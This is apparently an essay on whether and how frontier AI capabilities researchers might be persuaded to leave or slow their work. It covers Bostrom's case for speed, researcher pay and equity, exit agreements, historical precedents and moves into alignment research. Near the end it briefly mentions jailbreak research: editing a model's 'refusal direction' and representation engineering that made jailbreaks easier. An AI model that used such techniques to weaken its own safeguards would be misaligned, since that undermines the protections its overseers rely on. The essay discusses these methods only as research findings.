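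Joseph and Clyde both do capabilities work, and both want somebody to be able to slow it down. They have not stopped on their own, probably because, as Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic commented, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among companies.

### The case for speed

Some researchers think that slowing down would be wrong even if everyone did it. Bostrom, whose earlier book helped form Coxon's fears, has since written the most detailed argument for this view. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for severe heart disease, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but a patient who refuses it will eventually die of the disease.

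About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about six million more deaths. Bostrom expects it to prevent far more. He thinks it could cure diseases and reverse aging, so that everyone faces the same yearly risk of death as a healthy 20-year-old today. At that rate, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 for the average person alive now.

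Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately, with some chance *x* that it kills everyone, and never launching it. Launching gives the average person (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more expected years of life, and not launching gives 40. Launching is better if *x* is below about 97%.

Waiting may also make the launch safer, so Bostrom works out how long to wait in a range of scenarios. It is usually best to launch as soon as possible if the initial risk is low, and typically best to wait a few years if it is higher, unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow. He thinks researchers will learn most about safety once they have the finished system to study. In many scenarios, then, it is best to build the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before deploying it widely.

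Lab leaders have made similar promises in less mathematical form. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Sam Altman, in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, also expected enormous gains in quality of life from faster science. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered Bostrom's paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it".

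Researchers who accept this argument see a request to stop capabilities work as a proposal to let sick people die. But Amodei and Clark both signed "Pacing the Frontier", so a person can believe in these benefits and still want the option to slow down.

### Replies to the case for speed

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. That is still a lot of risk to accept, but Williams's estimate of the actual risk is well above it. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could fix aging, or how long it would take to get treatments to everybody.

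Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now, and says he leaves the interests of future generations to later work. If future generations count too, extinction is vastly worse than the loss of everyone alive, while a delay of some decades does them little harm. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile from that point of view if they made extinction less likely. Much of the disagreement is about whether to count future generations, and no survey of AI researchers can settle that.

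People can also reject the argument without caring about distant generations. Many parents would give up a chance of living for centuries to make it more likely that their children grow up. And unlike the heart patient, who decides about their own operation, a lab that launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked. Bostrom accepts that these people would choose differently from one another, and says that those who are old, sick or poor have reason to want an earlier launch than those who are young and comfortable. By that standard, lab researchers, who are mostly neither old nor poor, should be more patient than average on their own behalf. Those who are impatient on behalf of others are taking a risk for people who may not want it.

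Another reply is that medical progress may not require superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that effective anti-aging treatments developed without it could justify launching it much later. In his example, if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. If AI systems built only for science could bring it about, a researcher could work toward these treatments without helping to build superintelligence.

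Finally, Bostrom's preferred plan depends on someone being able to pause at the right moment. If Marks is right about commercial pressure and fear of competitors, the companies may reach superintelligence quickly and then be unable to stop. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. His argument therefore gives even impatient researchers a reason to want the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asks for, but little reason to leave their jobs now.

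A researcher can't ignore the deaths caused by delay just because a single resignation may delay advanced AI by only a few hours, or not at all, depending on how easily the lab finds a replacement. A smaller delay also brings a smaller gain in safety, so if a year's delay is a bad trade, an hour's delay probably is too.

### An illustration: how long is it worth waiting?

A simple calculation shows how much depends on impatience. Suppose that launching advanced AI today has a chance *p*₀ of ending in catastrophe, and that waiting *T* years reduces this to *p*₁. Suppose also that success becomes less valuable to a person at a yearly rate *r* while they wait, because they may die first and because they care less about later benefits. If a catastrophe is worth nothing, waiting is worthwhile when

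(1 − *p*₁) × e^(−*rT*) > 1 − *p*₀

which means that the longest acceptable wait is

*T* = ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)] / *r*

The table assumes that waiting halves the risk. The starting risks are the median answer in Grace and colleagues' survey (5%), the lower limit of Hubinger's estimate (10%) and Williams's estimate (70%).

| Risk now and after waiting | *r* = 0.1% a year | *r* = 1% a year | *r* = 5% a year |
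|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling to 2.5% | 26 years | 2.6 years | 6 months |
| 10%, falling to 5% | 54 years | 5.4 years | 1.1 years |
| 70%, falling to 35% | 773 years | 77 years | 15 years |

Two researchers who agree that the risk is 10%, and that more safety work would halve it, can still disagree about whether to wait one year or fifty if one is more impatient than the other. More evidence about the danger won't resolve their disagreement. Two equally impatient researchers will also differ greatly if one believes Hubinger and the other believes Williams. Anyone asking a researcher to stop should find out whether their disagreement comes from impatience or from different beliefs about the danger.

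A rate of 0.1% roughly fits a healthy person in their twenties who doesn't discount the future, since their yearly risk of death is below that. The figure of 54 years is too high even for them, because the risk rises with age. But a young researcher who only wants to live long enough to benefit from AI can wait a long time. If they are impatient anyway, they probably want something else, such as to see what happens or to save a sick parent. Bostrom's average person, with 40 years left, has a yearly risk of about 2.5%, which gives a wait of 2.2 years in the 10% case.

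The formula leaves out the value of life during the wait, and a catastrophe would take away those ordinary years too. In Bostrom's fuller model, discounting the future usually makes people more willing to wait, because they care more about the years they would lose soon and less about the centuries they might gain. With his figures of 40 and 1,400 years, and no difference in quality of life, including the ordinary years gives a longest acceptable wait of 2.2 years without discounting and 2.5 years with a 3% annual discount rate. At that rate, the simple formula would give only one year.

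The simple formula therefore best describes an extremely impatient person, one who expects life after advanced AI to be so much better that life before it hardly counts. Bostrom finds the same reversal when he assumes a large enough difference in quality of life, because discounting then favors an earlier launch.

The calculation also assumes that waiting reduces the risk. If other companies carry on and the risk stays at 10%, *p*₁ equals *p*₀ and no wait is worthwhile, however patient the person is. This is why the race matters so much to people at Anthropic. The formula also gives the longest wait that beats launching today rather than the best wait, which could be shorter if most of the safety gain comes in the first year.

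### What each motive requires of an alternative

Researchers who mainly enjoy the problems need other hard problems, enough computing power to work on them, and colleagues they respect. Many kinds of work could satisfy them, including some that would not reduce the risk.

Someone who wants the benefits of AI soon needs to be offered either work that produces some of them, as scientific AI might, or a limited delay. The length of the delay matters. Someone who discounts future benefits by 5% a year and believes the risk is 10% might accept another year of testing if it would halve the risk, but would refuse to wait ten years for the same result.

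Researchers who want a careful lab to win need some assurance about what other labs will do, which an ordinary job offer can't give them. Work on a slowdown that covers everyone might provide it, for example by finding ways for companies or countries to verify that their rivals have paused. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American labs, which he thought recent AI hacking incidents had made more achievable, but less optimistic about preventing a global race. These researchers may also want evidence that their current employer is not as different from its rivals as they believe.

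Money is easier to compare across jobs than the other things researchers want, but how well it compensates them depends on what they would lose by leaving. Standing among their peers is harder to replace. A researcher whose friends all work at frontier labs may see a well-paid job elsewhere as a step down, unless people they admire have already made a similar move.

People who have never thought hard about the risk need a technical discussion with someone they respect before they need an alternative. One discussion probably won't be enough, given how little effect Field's short readings had. Such discussions already happen at work in the labs, so a colleague is in a better position to start one than an outside campaigner.

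## What leaving costs and what money can make up

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab for a nearby nonprofit may take only a small salary cut. The bigger loss is usually unvested company shares, which can be worth several times the salary. Researchers who leave also lose access to unreleased models, and some foreign researchers lose the right to stay in the country.

### Salaries and shares

The salaries in the table come from job advertisements. The two lab posts are a research job on AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining*. The independent evaluator is METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The British government post is *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio* at the AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body. The Alan Turing Institute (2026) is Britain's national institute for AI research, and its salaries are closer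 to a university's.

| Employer | Advertised yearly salary | Company shares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $380,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| Anthropic | $350,000–$850,000 | Yes |
| METR | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| AI Security Institute | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| Alan Turing Institute | £96,000–£115,000 | No |

The top of METR's range is slightly above the top of OpenAI's, and METR will consider paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers with long experience. METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at the top labs, and these figures support that claim. The British salaries are much lower. The AI Security Institute adds a generous pension, but at the highest grade this is worth only about £21,600 a year. At most British universities, only professors earn as much as the Turing Institute was offering.

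Stock makes the pay gap much larger. OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. A researcher who gets that average and a salary in the middle of OpenAI's range earns $1.94 million a year. The middle of METR's range is about $394,000. Moving would therefore cost this researcher about $1.55 million a year, of which only $46,000 is salary. Californian and federal taxes would take roughly half of the difference, leaving a loss of more than $700,000 a year.

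The $1.5 million is an average for all staff, and a few very large awards probably raise it, so a typical engineer may lose less and a sought-after researcher much more. Figures from other offices and companies suggest that it is the right order of magnitude. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports total staff costs of £258 million for 110 people. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* divides most of that into £87 million in salaries and £168 million in shares. The average salary was about £790,000, more than five times the highest salary in the AI Security Institute's advertisement. In London, unlike in Berkeley, a researcher who leaves for safety work can expect to lose a lot of salary as well as shares.

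Anthropic spent about $322,000 per employee in a recent quarter, including benefits and payroll taxes, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Nearly two-thirds of that was stock. Over a year, it amounts to $1.3 million per employee. The true figure is higher because Anthropic had not yet begun to count the cost of its *restricted stock units*, which are shares promised to employees once certain conditions are met. One condition was that the company go public, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains.

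Few funders could match these sums for many people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once said that with a billion dollars he might try to bribe people to leave AI development for the equivalent of an island. At $1.55 million a year each, a billion dollars would cover five years of lost pay for about 130 researchers. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, though many of them don't do research.

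The benefit to a researcher's own survival doesn't make up for the pay cut either. In one forum calculation, a researcher's alignment work was assumed to have a 5% chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points. Americans' willingness to pay to avoid small risks of death implies a value of about $6.5 million per life, so the improvement in the researcher's own chance of survival would be worth about $16,000. The work could still be enormously valuable to everyone else, but a researcher would have to care about other people to accept the pay cut for that reason.

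### Models, colleagues and visas

Many scientists accept lower pay for work they prefer. In 2004 the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual postdoctoral biologists had received from different employers. Employers who let them publish their research offered about 25% less. A 25% cut would bring the pay of the OpenAI researcher in the example down to about $1.45 million, still far above the METR salary. Someone may give up more pay for a job they believe reduces the risk of extinction than for the right to publish, but nobody has measured how much more.

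Lab work has benefits besides pay. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier and Chandar, 2026) describes how lab staff use models months ahead of anything available to the public. At OpenAI, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works. Someone used to this may feel that joining a university is like moving back in time.

Outside jobs can replace some of this access. The AI Security Institute offers researchers access to several frontier models before release and what it calls ample computing power. That should satisfy researchers who want to study the newest systems, though not those who want to design the next one. The institute can also offer clever colleagues and influence over government decisions, but it can't easily preserve a researcher's standing among friends who still judge one another by their contributions to the latest model.

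A foreign researcher may also need a new visa sponsor. The main US visa for skilled workers, the H-1B, depends on an employer, and a person who resigns generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* advertises likely sponsorship outside the annual visa lottery, from which nonprofit research organizations can be exempt. A grant for independent research does not by itself provide a sponsor. The biology post at the British government's AI Security Institute requires security clearances that normally call for about ten years' residence in the UK, which excludes most people who would have to move there for the job.

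### How staff earn and sell their shares

Employees earn their shares over time, a process called *vesting*. On a common schedule, a quarter of the award vests after a year and the rest monthly over the next three years. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes this schedule for options held by Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao. (An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price.) Someone who resigns normally keeps what has vested and loses the rest.

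Labs have changed these schedules to compete for staff. OpenAI decided in 2025 to end the six-month wait before new employees' shares began to vest. Jacobs, in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, notes that companies use such waits to discourage people from leaving early. Ending the wait made OpenAI more attractive to join, but it also let a new hire with doubts leave after three months with some shares, which Coxon could not do at Anthropic.

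Until a company's shares trade publicly, even vested shares are hard to sell. Labs have arranged occasional sales, often with rules that favor long service. In 2025 Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years at the company sell up to 20% of their shares, with a limit of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). In a much larger sale that October, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each (The Decoder, *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*). Sellers had to have held their OpenAI shares for two years.

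These sales have already made hundreds of researchers and other staff rich enough to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), and OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more in shares that August. But employees also learned from the sales that they could make more by waiting. Anthropic's April 2026 sale was at $25.91 a share, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Seven months later, the company offered shares to the public at $83. Anyone who had sold in April to pay for a new career got less than a third of the later price.

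### What Anthropic's flotation changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, so staff no longer have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. But their sales are still limited by a *lock-up*, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a fixed period after a company goes public. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes how the lock-up ends in stages. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its annual results, probably early in 2027. More shares become available during 2027. The founders must keep most of theirs for up to a year.

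The lock-up also covers former employees, so neither resigning nor staying lets people sell sooner, and a researcher who wants to leave needn't wait for it to end unless they need the cash. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that after the first two opportunities to sell, most current staff must schedule sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making the plan and selling. A careful person could spend the months before resigning on such plans, but the plans affect when someone leaves more than what leaving costs them.

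Unvested shares are a much stronger reason to stay. At the end of September, Anthropic employees had paper gains of $119 billion on their options, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*. They also had stock units for 1.03 billion shares that they had not yet earned through service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old*. Those units were worth about $85 billion at the offer price. As a group, staff therefore had more to gain from awards they had not yet earned than from their vested options, though these figures omit shares they already owned outright.

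Those averages combine two very different groups, recent hires and early employees. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four-fifths of the current staff have been there less than two years. Many of the earliest employees have options that cost less than a dollar a share. Hill, a marketplace for private shares, estimated that 598 employees other than the founders would hold at least $100 million each. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees could have at least $1 million in vested shares. Neither firm had access to individual holdings.

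Suppose a researcher joined at the end of 2025 with stock units then worth $2 million, vesting evenly over four years. At the share price then, $17.66, they expected to earn about $500,000 in shares each year. At $83 a share, the same award is worth $9.4 million, and they earn about $196,000 a month. Leaving after one year would cost them about $7 million. A colleague who joined in 2021 may have tens of millions of dollars in vested shares, so another year's award would add little. That colleague can afford to leave, but the newer researcher now has much more reason to stay than when they accepted the job.

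Evidence from other companies suggests that some people do leave after their company goes public. In 2015 the economist Shai Bernstein compared US technology companies that went public with others that filed to do so but withdrew. He isolated the effect of going public by using stock market falls shortly after filing, which led some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research. Inventors were more likely to leave the companies that went public, but those companies also attracted new inventors.

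People who become rich usually keep working. A 2017 study of Swedish lottery winners by David Cesarini and colleagues found that winners' yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize. A researcher made rich by the flotation will probably still want a job, and can afford to take one that pays badly. Anyone planning to make the request at Anthropic should therefore start with people who joined early, because they lose least by leaving and some could pay for their own research or a colleague's.

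### Exit agreements at OpenAI

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI also risked losing their vested shares, or the chance to sell them, unless they promised never to criticize the company or reveal that they had made the promise. The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these terms in Vox. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

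Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. The threat could work even if OpenAI never carried it out, because a departing employee had no safe way to find out whether the company was bluffing.

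OpenAI removed the promise from its standard exit papers that month. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and it released them from earlier promises unless those promises were mutual. After further complaints, it said that current and former employees would be able to sell shares on the same terms. Former employees took part in the August 2026 buyback (Walter 2026, *OpenAI-Aktie*). Anthropic used similar promises in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against people with safety concerns.

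Former employees still have to keep technical and commercial secrets. A researcher can now criticize OpenAI without losing shares, but can't publish its training methods to support the criticism. Those who keep their shares still benefit financially if the lab succeeds, which may weaken their credibility as critics. A few hours with an employment lawyer could clarify most of this before someone resigns, and paying for that time would be one of the cheapest offers to make along with the request.

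### Existing help for people who leave

The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours now seeks out lab staff. Its page *What should you do next?* first asks whether the reader works at a frontier AI company or expects to soon. Its advisers offer free one-on-one conversations about how to use what the page calls rare expertise and influence that may soon disappear. The examples include people who left OpenAI for government or independent research, but also current employees who pressed the company about its political activities, so an adviser may encourage someone to stay. These conversations suit a senior researcher who has money and wants introductions, but they don't replace lost pay.

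Grants can cover a gap between jobs. People moving into safety work have received support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund concerned with catastrophic risks, and from Coefficient Giving, the large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants have mostly been in the tens of thousands of dollars. That is enough for a recent graduate to study for some months, but it is less than two weeks' pay for many lab researchers. For someone with savings, having an outside expert approve the plan may matter more than the money.

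Fellowships mostly serve beginners. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists programs for people outside the usual route into AI research. ARENA, a bootcamp in London, teaches engineers the skills for alignment work, and LASR Labs helps small teams write a first safety paper in 13 weeks, with a stipend of £15,000. MATS, the best-known program, pays $1,250 a week for a 12-week project with a mentor. The mentor often works at a major lab, and the program often leads to a job at one. A capabilities researcher with ten years' experience could end up working under a former colleague and then being hired back by the lab they had left.

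The MATS Residency fits senior people much better. It pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months. Residents also get a lot of independence, help with visas and a computing budget with no fixed limit. Even the top salary is 85% less than the OpenAI researcher's $1.94 million, but residents can live on it in Berkeley while they find out whether safety research suits them. The residency takes up to 30 people a year, and the next round opens in March 2027.

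Larkin's list also includes M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy. The new Anthropic Residency is also for established technical leaders, but it places them at a frontier lab. The selective full-time programs accept roughly 3% to 10% of applicants, and Anthropic's fellowship for newcomers accepts about 1.6%.

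Experienced lab researchers would probably beat those odds, but they may have to wait to apply. Many programs admit people once or twice a year, and a researcher may decide to leave after a single alarming week at work. If the next deadline is four months away, their doubts may fade, or another lab may try to hire them. A small fund that decided within days and paid a salary for six months would cover the wait and give them time to apply for a permanent post. It would be close to the scholarship with little paperwork that one forum writer proposed.

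### Paying former Soviet scientists

The closest measured precedent comes from the end of the Soviet Union, when weapons scientists suddenly lost most of their income. Western governments feared that some would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding civilian research in 1994.

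Scientists at weapons institutes sent the center proposals, and the participating governments chose which ones to pay for. Weapons scientists generally had to make up at least half of a project's team. The center paid them tax-free and directly, so that their institutes couldn't keep the money, and it sent staff to check on the work. Most scientists kept their old jobs and worked on the projects part-time, and the program did not forbid them to keep developing weapons for Russia. Its purpose was to stop them from working for hostile states, a much narrower goal than ending weapons research.

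In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber tested whether this kind of help worked by surveying 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists who had received Western grants were significantly less likely to say so. But the grants were not assigned at random, and scientists with good foreign contacts may have found it easier to win them and been less attracted to those countries anyway. The survey also measured only what scientists said they would consider, and it is much easier to say yes on a questionnaire than to move to one of those countries.

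*Saving Soviet Science* (2017), by the economist Ina Ganguli, had a stronger design, although it covered scientists in general rather than weapons experts. In 1993 a foundation set up by the financier George Soros gave more than 28,000 scientists emergency grants of $500, about a year's pay for many of them. Scientists qualified if they had recently published at least three articles in leading journals. Ganguli compared people just above and just below this threshold, who should have been similar apart from the grant. For scientists near the threshold, the money more than doubled publications and made them significantly more likely to remain in science, and these effects outlasted the grants.

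Both studies concern people who had lost their income, so $500 was a large sum to them. Lab researchers still have their income, and matching a year's pay for the OpenAI researcher would take $1.94 million. Their employers, unlike a bankrupt Soviet institute, can also offer them more money to stay. Jacobs reports that after Meta tried to recruit OpenAI staff in 2025 with offers that sometimes reached hundreds of millions of dollars, OpenAI gave some researchers and engineers one-time bonuses, a few of them worth millions.

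Researchers who have already resigned are in a position closer to the Soviet scientists'. They have lost their salary and want to continue in research, and a rival lab may be the easiest place to do it. Ganguli's result suggests that a modest grant at this point can keep someone in the work they prefer, although a former lab researcher with savings is still much richer than anyone she studied. The precedent is therefore better evidence for funding people who have just left than for paying people to leave.

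### Does paying people to leave attract others?

A reader of Soares's request warned that hiring people away from capabilities work would reward them for entering it. If working at a frontier lab qualifies someone for a well-paid safety job later, an ambitious student who can't find a safety job now has a reason to join the lab first. The reader had talked to people in the field and expected some of them to respond to this incentive.

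Governments have often used a similar policy in fishing, paying owners to retire boats when a fleet was catching too many fish. In the 1990s the US government spent about $25 million to remove 79 boats from the New England groundfish fleet. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found in 2000 that dozens of boats with unused permits had since begun fishing and replaced some of the lost capacity. This is mostly evidence of replacement, since the owners of those boats may not have been hoping for a buyout of their own.

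In a 2005 economic model by Colin Clark, Gordon Munro and Rashid Sumaila, owners who expect a future buyout invest in more boats than they otherwise would, because the government will share the cost if there turn out to be too many. An unexpected buyout doesn't have this effect, but governments that have paid once find it hard to convince owners that they won't pay again.

The programs for Soviet scientists had a similar problem. In 2007 the same auditors, by then renamed the Government Accountability Office, reviewed a separate US Department of Energy program that paid weapons scientists to do civilian work. In the 97 projects they examined, more than half of the scientists had never claimed any weapons experience. The program was meant to occupy an aging group of weapons experts, but officials at ten institutes in Russia and Ukraine said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists.

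The incentive is probably weaker at frontier labs. A person who can already earn $1.94 million a year for capabilities work gains little from the prospect of a $400,000 safety job afterwards. The reader who had suggested the hiring also doubted that many people could learn to program well enough to exploit the scheme and still lack better options. The incentive would most likely attract people who want safety careers and would otherwise avoid the labs. They already have some reason to join one, because safety employers value experience with frontier models. Special payments for leavers would strengthen that reason, so the objection is a good argument against large payments but a weak one against modest help.

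Paying less than the market rate, as the same reader proposed, reduces the attraction further. METR and the MATS Residency already do this, once shares count as pay. Another remedy is to pay for useful work rather than for the resignation itself, so that an employer can turn down someone with little to contribute. Funders could also support students and independent researchers on the same terms as lab leavers, which would give people who want safety careers less reason to go through a lab. One commenter on Soares's post asked for such support because students otherwise have to choose between learning skills that employers want and learning about alignment.

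A funder that wanted to make larger payments could limit them to people who worked at a lab before the announcement. The Soros grants worked similarly, because applicants had to have already published three articles. But a cutoff at the end of 2024 would exclude more than four-fifths of Anthropic's current staff, including most of those with the most unvested shares to lose. The funder would also have to refuse later applicants, some of them frightened and sincere, or people would come to expect another round of payments.

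## Moving to alignment research

People who ask researchers to stop working on capabilities most often suggest alignment research instead. A capabilities researcher can do it with familiar tools, and sometimes without changing employer. But the job has changed a lot since 2022. AI agents now do part of it better and much more cheaply than people with years of experience, and a newcomer from capabilities would find that part the easiest.

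### Which skills carry over

Alex Irpan had worked on robotics at Google for eight years when he joined Google DeepMind's safety team in July 2024. He wrote in *Switching to AI Safety* (2024) that he had always cared more about the software that chooses a robot's actions than about the robot. He preferred reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good actions, and researchers were finding new uses for it in language models. He expected other fields to run into problems that roboticists already knew, and planned to choose projects that used this experience while he caught up on the rest. About 15 months after joining the team, he was a lead author of a paper on consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not a prompt contains flattery or a trick for getting past its safeguards.

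Leo Gao, who argued with lc in EleutherAI's chat, had helped build that group's language models. He later led a study at OpenAI of sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into parts a person can try to interpret. His team trained one with 16 million such parts on GPT-4 and measured how the results changed with size. Both tasks are ordinary capabilities engineering, which the team applied to interpretability.

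Geoffrey Irving has moved between capabilities and alignment work for longer. He led teams that built DeepMind's first large language models, became chief scientist of the British government's AI Security Institute, and now heads research at Resolution, an alignment nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. All three moves succeeded, but people who try alignment research and give up rarely write about it.

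Working without a reliable score is probably the hardest thing to learn. In capabilities work, a test usually shows within days whether an idea helped. Alignment researchers often ask questions that no test can settle, such as whether a model that behaves well under observation would also behave well with real power. They have to decide what would count as evidence and whether a result on today's models will hold for stronger ones. Resolution's founders think people develop this judgment through long experience and intensive mentorship, so an excellent engineer may be a beginner at it.

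The mathematics is less of a barrier than it used to be. In the early 2010s, Irpan stayed away from AI safety because most of it was abstract theory, which he enjoyed but didn't expect to matter. He joined the field once it had plenty of experimental work.

### Staying at the lab or going outside

The easiest way to move is to transfer within the same lab. The researcher keeps their shares, visa and colleagues, and can still use models that outsiders can't. Some experiments need that access. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one in which an AI agent corrected the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent brought the model's score on a behavioral audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. An outside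 group could not have run the experiment, because only Anthropic had the early version.

The 2023 forum post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that researchers outside the labs do worse alignment work because they lack computing power, know-how and access to the newest models. It also predicts that the people building AI will be less likely to read outside researchers' work. One reader doubted that working with the newest models matters much.

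Chen and colleagues' main study suggests that outside research can reach a lab through its AI agents even if nobody there reads it. Their agents reviewed the published literature before proposing ways to fix a model. Of the proposals for reducing power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly in a form that researchers at Stanford had invented. To make the model resist jailbreaks, the agents edited a "refusal direction" inside it, which participants in the MATS fellowship had helped to discover. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents closed 21% of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29%.

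Resolution's founders considered joining a lab, which would have solved their problems with security and model access. They decided against it partly because they may discover that alignment is harder than the labs hope, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also think safety teams at the labs have settled on too few approaches and get drawn into urgent work. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026), who co-founded a frontier lab, also valued the group's freedom to raise the alarm about such labs.

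Resolution has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the money will pay for AI agents and small and medium experiments, but not large training runs, so a pretraining specialist would have to give up the work they do best. Salaries are well above nonprofit norms but do not match lab equity.

Universities usually give researchers the most freedom to choose questions and publish answers, but the lowest pay and the least computing power. Outside grants help a little. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research. That amount is less than four years' pay for the OpenAI researcher in the earlier example. Companies that sell alignment tools, such as the interpretability firm Goodfire, can offer shares. But their customers mostly want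 products that work better, and research there will tend to follow that demand.

Freedom to publish also varies between labs. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers fool machine-learning systems, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic partly because obstacles to publishing frustrated him, according to Willison's *Career Update*. Resolution plans to publish quickly by default, after checking whether a result could do harm.

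Researchers inside a lab have less influence on its products than it might seem. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the company needs one model to meet perhaps a hundred requirements. A change that improves safety can interfere with several of the others in ways nobody predicted. A researcher may therefore have a good fix and still fail to get it into the product.

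Labs also close safety teams. In 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. In February 2026 the company disbanded its mission alignment team and gave the members other roles, as Ropek reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). Anyone who transfers to stop doing capabilities work should ask beforehand where they would go if their team closed. Jobs at nonprofits aren't secure either. Resolution has only one funder for now, and $52 million of its grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing it needs.

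### How many people the field can take

The 2023 post described a field with more qualified people than jobs. More recently, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* described "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". Both descriptions can be accurate, because there can be many good ideas but too few salaried positions and managers for people to pursue them. Resolution's founders add that funders can't spend faster now partly because there aren't enough experienced people who could start new teams.

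Beginners face a different market. MATS takes about 120 fellows per round, with about 100 mentors. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, around 600 applicants for its experimental projects reached the third stage of selection in summer 2026. That is about five for each place in the whole program, without counting applicants for its other projects.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028 and doesn't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring. It wants engineers, so it might still hire a strong lab engineer with little alignment experience. But if a tenth of the 1,134 people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to move there, they would outnumber its planned staff. The labs' own safety teams could take more people, though the labs don't publish how many transfers they would accept. It is therefore reasonable to suggest alignment jobs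 when making the request to a few senior researchers, but not when making it to a thousand people.

### When alignment research helps capabilities

Alignment research can make AI more capable, and Irpan lists several cases. Safety-minded researchers worked out scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power, and labs now depend on them to build frontier models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, also began largely as alignment research, with Irving among its developers. It led to InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. Better tests gave engineers clearer targets. Open-source enthusiasts took up representation engineering, a way of steering a model through its internal activity, because it made jailbreaks easier, which helped misuse more than capabilities.

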